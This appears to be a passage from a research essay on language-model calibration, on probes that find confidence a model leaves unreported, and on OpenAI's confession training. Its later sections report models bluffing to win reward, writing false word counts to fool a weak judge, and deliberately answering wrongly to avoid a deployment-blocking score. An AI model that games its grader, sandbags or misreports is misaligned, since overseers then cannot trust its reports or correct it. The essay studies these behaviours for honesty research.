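With λ = 1, the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting 0.58 when the true probability *p* is 0.7, and 0.91 when *p* is 0.95. The optimal report always rises with *p*, so anyone who knows λ can recover *p* from the report. The expected reward also rises with *p*, so the model has no incentive to answer wrongly.

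With either penalty alone, the model would still do best to report its answer confidence honestly. With only the penalty on wrong answers, its best report is always *r* = 0 and *a* = *p*. Yet for Qwen2.5-7B on unfamiliar subjects, that penalty alone lowered ECE from 0.20 to 0.15, while the penalty on right answers alone gave an ECE of 0.21. The improvement therefore can't come from a change in the optimal answer confidence. Perhaps lowering *r* also lowers *a*, which corrects some of the remaining overconfidence.

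These are the results for Qwen3-8B, trained on maths:

| Training | Maths: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier | Other subjects: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 66.6% | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.31 | 47.2% | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Correctness − Brier | 66.0% | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 51.0% | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.15 | 0.83 | 0.13 | 51.6% | 0.17 | 0.69 | 0.23 |

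### Checking a repair

A repair can lower ECE without making a model's confidence useful, so developers should also measure a proper score such as the Brier score. A model that always states 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 on any test. On unfamiliar subjects, RL-ARC cut the ECE of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.49 before training to 0.16, but the Brier score was still 0.26, slightly worse than stating 50% every time. It was this poor because the model's confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.54), a problem that no temperature or other order-preserving correction could have fixed.

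The test questions should include kinds that were not used to fit the repair. The temperature fitted on Alpaca and the predictor trained on maths would both have seemed to work if tested only on data similar to their training data.

Developers also need to check that the repaired model still tries to answer. Yang and colleagues found that training Llama 3.2 3B on the Brier score alone gave the lowest average ECE of any method, 0.081, but cut accuracy from 43.9% to 23.3%. Averages can obscure smaller losses, so developers should report accuracy on hard questions separately. Ma and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B scored 90.2% on MATH-500 with both DCPO and the combined reward, but on the harder AIME 2024 contest it scored 41.6% with DCPO and 32.8% with the combined reward. That contest has only 30 problems, so the gap is fewer than three problems per run, and a developer would need a larger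 set of hard questions to confirm it.

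## Calibrated reports and honest reports

Calibration error and the Brier score both compare a model's reports with outcomes. A report is honest, however, if it matches the model's own estimate, even if that estimate is wrong. Testing honesty therefore requires some way to find out what the model estimates.

### Honest without being calibrated, and the reverse

Suppose a forecaster believes that each of 100 claims is 90% likely to be true, and says so, but only 60 of them are true. Her reports are honest but badly calibrated. A second forecaster believes that half of her claims are 95% likely to be true and the other half 45% likely, and the claims in each half turn out to be true at those rates. She reports 70% for every claim. Her reports are perfectly calibrated, because 70% of all the claims are true, but none of them matches what she believes.

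The Brier score penalizes the second forecaster, who averages 0.21 when honest reports would have averaged 0.15. It does so only because her private estimates are accurate. If every claim really were 70% likely, her dishonest reports would score better than honest ones.

Under a strictly proper score, a forecaster does best to report her estimate honestly, because she has no better information. Training strengthens whatever reports fit the outcomes. It can do this by improving the estimate behind a report or by changing only the number the model writes. Temperature scaling deliberately changes only the number, so it can make the reports calibrated without making anything inside the network less certain.

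### Lost estimates and unused ones

Suppose that after training that rewards only correctness, a model states 100% confidence in nearly every answer. Training may have removed the network's internal distinction between likely and doubtful answers. In that case, the model is miscalibrated but not dishonest, since it has no other estimate to report. If the distinction survives but doesn't affect what the model writes, the model is arguably both miscalibrated and dishonest.

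The reward doesn't determine which of these happens, because a model gets the same reward whether it keeps or discards the distinction between a 51% chance and a 99% one.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, studied what happens to such unrewarded information in small models. They pretrained the models to predict sequences from an artificial process with two hidden parts, so they knew the correct estimate of each part exactly. They then trained the models further with objectives that depended on only one part, and used probes to see what happened to the information about the other. A probe is a small classifier or predictor trained on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes input.

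After supervised fine-tuning, the model's decisions responded only 15% as much to the ignored information that helps predict the next token, although a probe could recover that information 98% as well as before. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model reached the same reward and left decisions as responsive as before. When Li and colleagues removed the penalty, which most current training recipes also omit, decisions could stop responding to the information while it stayed recoverable.

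The models lost information almost completely only when they were trained with heavy weight decay for ten times the usual length. Weight decay steadily shrinks any weights that the objective doesn't maintain. Even then, the models lost only information that neither the objective nor next-token prediction needed. A model can therefore give the same report for different true probabilities while its activations still differ.

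### Before and after further training

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* gave early evidence that language models have estimates of their own accuracy. Kadavath and colleagues asked models with up to 52 billion parameters to judge whether their own sampled answers were true. They also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. Models trained to do this on trivia could partly distinguish the maths, programming and story-completion questions they could answer from those they couldn't, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated on these new tasks.

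The models' predicted chance of success rose when the prompt included a relevant source. Two models of about equal capability were each somewhat better at predicting their own success than the other's, so they had probably learned something beyond how hard the questions were. Nearly all the models in this 2022 study were base models, so the results show that models had an estimate of their own success before later training, but not how that training affects it.

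In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) used supervised fine-tuning to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on HotpotQA, which made it much more likely to invent answers to unanswerable questions. A probe trained on the original model to separate answerable from unanswerable questions still worked well on the fine-tuned model without adjustment. Much of the lost honesty returned after only 60 training updates on suitable examples.

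The researchers also restored honesty by resetting selected neurons to their original weights and making small compensating changes. On questions about things that don't exist, the F1 score rose from 35% to 72%. This score combines the share of unanswerable questions the model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. Accuracy on HotpotQA hardly changed. But resetting weights could bring back a lost ability as well as a hidden one, so the unchanged probe is better evidence that the distinction survived.

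Reinforcement learning can produce a similar gap. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained 3-billion-parameter models on logic puzzles that ask whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. The models received a fixed reward for answering "derivable", even without a proof. They received a reward for "underivable" only if they also correctly listed everything that does follow, which the starting model managed in 77% of its attempts. If both rewards are 1 point, bluffing scores 1 and an honest attempt averages 0.77. With rewards like these, models often learned to answer "derivable" almost every time.

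A probe fitted before this training still separated the two kinds of puzzle in ten such models, with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.99. With its original cutoff, however, the probe classified 55% to 98% of the underivable puzzles as derivable, in line with the models' new answers. Training had preserved the difference between the two kinds of puzzle but shifted the internal signal towards the bluff. It had therefore neither destroyed the estimate nor left it untouched behind a false report.

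Further training can also bring answers closer to what a model represents, but it does not always do so. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions on two judgements, one of which was whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not, and post-training made the answers worse on average. The drop was equivalent to an AUROC falling from 0.50 to about 0.40. When the prompt stated how common AI texts were, base models adjusted their odds too little and most post-trained models adjusted them too much.

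The other judgement was whether a statement containing a negation was true. Probes could detect whether the statement was true almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered poorly, and post-training corrected their answers. Laubrock also found that adding 2,000 labelled news texts to the fine-tuning data improved authorship judgements on newspaper and textbook passages but reversed them on chat messages. A small amount of training data can therefore improve or worsen how a model uses information it already represents.

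*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tracked an OLMo 3 model through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. The model's accuracy at recalling information from the prompt fell from 59% to 51%, while probe accuracy showed no clear trend. The paper warns that the lack of a clear trend doesn't prove the encoded information stayed constant.

### Stated confidence against a probe

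Those before-and-after studies tested refusals, verdicts and recall, but studies of stated probabilities mostly examine models after training. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when asked for a percentage. On questions where their stated confidence is nearly useless, probes reach AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8.

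Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, made this comparison for forecasts of news events. They trained probes to predict whether each forecast would turn out right. Eternis-Forecaster 8B is a version of Qwen3-8B trained by reinforcement learning to forecast, and the two GLM models are general-purpose:

| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
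|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

For the specialist forecaster, the probe ranked forecasts no better than stated confidence did. When the forecaster stated a probability of 93%, it was right 70% of the time, and a simple recalibration could fix much of that error without looking inside the model. The probe also had the advantage of training on known outcomes. The GLM results are stronger evidence of unreported information because the probes ranked forecasts better. After Sarfati and colleagues removed cases where the reasoning had already revealed the answer or a probability, the probe's lead in AUROC was still 0.11 for GLM-4.5-Air, but for GLM-4.7-Flash it was 0.055 and not statistically significant.

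They also tested Qwen3-8B on competition maths, with and without DCPO, the method that rewards the answer and the confidence separately. A probe fitted to the model without DCPO had an AUROC of 0.894, and a second probe, fitted to the DCPO-trained model, had 0.929. Some of the questions used to fit the second probe had also appeared in the model's training. DCPO evidently didn't destroy the signal, but it explicitly rewards good confidence reports, so the result is only weak evidence about correctness-only training. After DCPO, recalibrated stated confidence had a slightly lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143).

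*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 30 models on classification tasks, using answer probability as the measure of internal confidence. On average, stated confidence tracked this probability only weakly from question to question. Instruction-tuned models often stated higher confidence than base models, had larger gaps between stated and internal confidence, and were worse calibrated.

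### Is the estimate a belief?

Suppose a model assigns an answer a probability of 0.98 and states 90% confidence in it, while a probe on its activations computes 0.6. The stated 90% is too low by one internal measure and too high by the other, so whether the model is honest depends on which number counts as its own estimate. Checking its calibration doesn't require settling that question.

A probe's output is a doubtful measure of the model's own uncertainty. A probe trained on thousands of marked answers could learn that a model does badly on sports questions, even if nothing in the model treats those questions as uncertain. Someone could likewise learn a human forecaster's weak subjects from her record without knowing how uncertain she felt.

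*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) gives some support to this worry. It trained one probe to predict stated confidence and another to predict accuracy, and found that their weights were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. Models may therefore compute the confidence they state from something other than the signal that best predicts accuracy. Perpendicular weights don't prove the two signals are unrelated, though, because two probes can read different activations that rise and fall together.

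Calling an estimate a belief makes more sense when it responds to evidence and guides what the model does. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) finds that internal confidence signals drive Gemma 3 27B's decisions to abstain. Probes of the model's activations just before it answered explained 39% of the variation in its stated confidence but only modestly predicted whether the answer was right (AUROC 0.59). The researchers found no evidence that the model drew on any further knowledge of correctness when deciding to abstain. At least in this test, the model acted on a rather poor estimate and did not seem to be hiding a better one.

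*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) finds that a model retrieves its stated confidence from a signal it computed earlier, and that this signal contains more than token probabilities. In the forecasting experiments by Sarfati and colleagues, changing the news articles in the prompt moved the stated probability and the probe's output in the same direction in 84% of cases. Stated confidence is therefore not arbitrary, even when it is badly calibrated.

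"Estimate" is still the safer word for most of these signals. A probe that outperforms a model's stated confidence shows that the activations contain information the model did not report. To show that the model is dishonest, researchers would also need evidence that it uses this information as its own estimate when it acts.

### Paying for honesty separately

A developer who can't observe a model's estimate can still try to remove the model's reasons for misreporting it. OpenAI has tested this idea by training models to confess. As Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, the model completes a task and earns the usual reward. It then writes a separate report stating what a good answer should have done, whether its own answer did so, and any uncertainties or judgement calls. A second model scores this report only for honesty. The score doesn't affect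 the reward for the task, so a model that cheated can admit it and keep the reward it gained by cheating.

Confessing can be a model's best choice even if the judge can sometimes be fooled. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so it gets more reward by cheating. If the judge would believe a false denial 50% of the time but accept an honest admission 90% of the time, the model does best to confess. Barak and colleagues expect honest admissions to be easier to check than denials, because the model can point to exactly what it did wrong.

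They tested this with a deliberately weak judge that was bad at counting words. The model had to write sentences with specified numbers of words. During training, it learned to put false word counts, such as "(12)", after its sentences, and the judge became worse at detecting failures in the answers. The same judge also scored the confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

In a later training run, the OpenAI researchers compared confessions before and after training, on kinds of misbehaviour the training hadn't covered. When the model had misbehaved, it became more likely to report that it had failed an objective as a result, and less likely to report being unsure whether the misbehaviour had happened. When it hadn't misbehaved, its confessions changed little, so it wasn't simply learning to admit to everything. Results got worse on one test, in which a model deliberately gives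 wrong answers to avoid a score that would block its deployment. The model often admitted that its answers were wrong, but not why.

This improvement may reflect thoroughness more than honesty. A model that used to say it was unsure may have learned to check its work more carefully. Barak and colleagues find that failures to confess come more often from confusion than from intentional misbehaviour. A stricter test would be to apply the training to a model that lies in its confessions and check whether it stops lying.

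A confession can give an honest verdict without giving a calibrated probability. If the judge rewards only a correct verdict, like the employer who paid the forecaster a fixed fee, the model's best report is "complied" whether it estimates a 60% or a 99% chance that it followed an instruction. The model could state its confidence in the section on uncertainties, but it has a reason to do so accurately only if the judge rewards that. Asking for a probability of compliance and scoring it with a proper rule would give the model that reason, provided the judge could determine whether it had followed the instruction.

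Separating the rewards removes the incentive to lie only while confessions don't affect the task reward. If a developer later subtracts points for what the model admits, the model again has a reason to hide its mistakes, just as a forecaster has a reason to misreport when she has other money at stake. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model may answer the questions it is asked honestly and still leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about. In many of their tests, a monitor looking for signs of particular influences on a model did worse with the model's confession than with its written reasoning, although the confession helped in some cases.

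### What developers ask for and measure

Anthropic treats calibration as part of honesty. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's definition includes asserting only what the model believes, expressing appropriate uncertainty, not guessing when confidence is low, and not creating false impressions. Kadavath and colleagues used "honesty" in a similarly broad sense in 2022. Under such a definition, an overconfident model falls short of honesty even if it accurately reports how confident it is.

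Public tests of released models usually count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions instead of checking probabilities. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions and gives more correct and more incorrect answers, for a slightly lower net score. If the net score is right answers minus wrong ones, slightly fewer than half of the additional answers were right. The newer model may overestimate its chances of being right, or it may estimate them accurately but be more willing to guess. Measuring its confidence in those answers would help distinguish the two explanations.

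The same card describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It is more willing to state known falsehoods when instructed to, provided that it expects them to do little harm. A calibration score might not detect this failure of honesty. The two releases may differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show which stage of training caused either change.

Independent tests provide some of the missing measurements, though only for particular tasks. In the GLM-4.5-Air forecasts, for example, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.255. In a pilot study, Laubrock asked four commercial models whether German chat messages came from a person or an AI, and how confident they were. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had written the AI messages, but they identified at most 14% and 7% of their own, respectively.

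The models' confidence ratings sometimes contained much more information than their verdicts. Across five versions of the prompt, Claude Opus 4.6's ratings separated AI messages from human ones with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.90, and GPT-5.4's with 0.53 to 0.73. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.20 to 0.34, which means its ratings ranked the messages in the wrong order more often than not. These models have no public base versions, so the pilot can't show whether pretraining or later training produced the difference.
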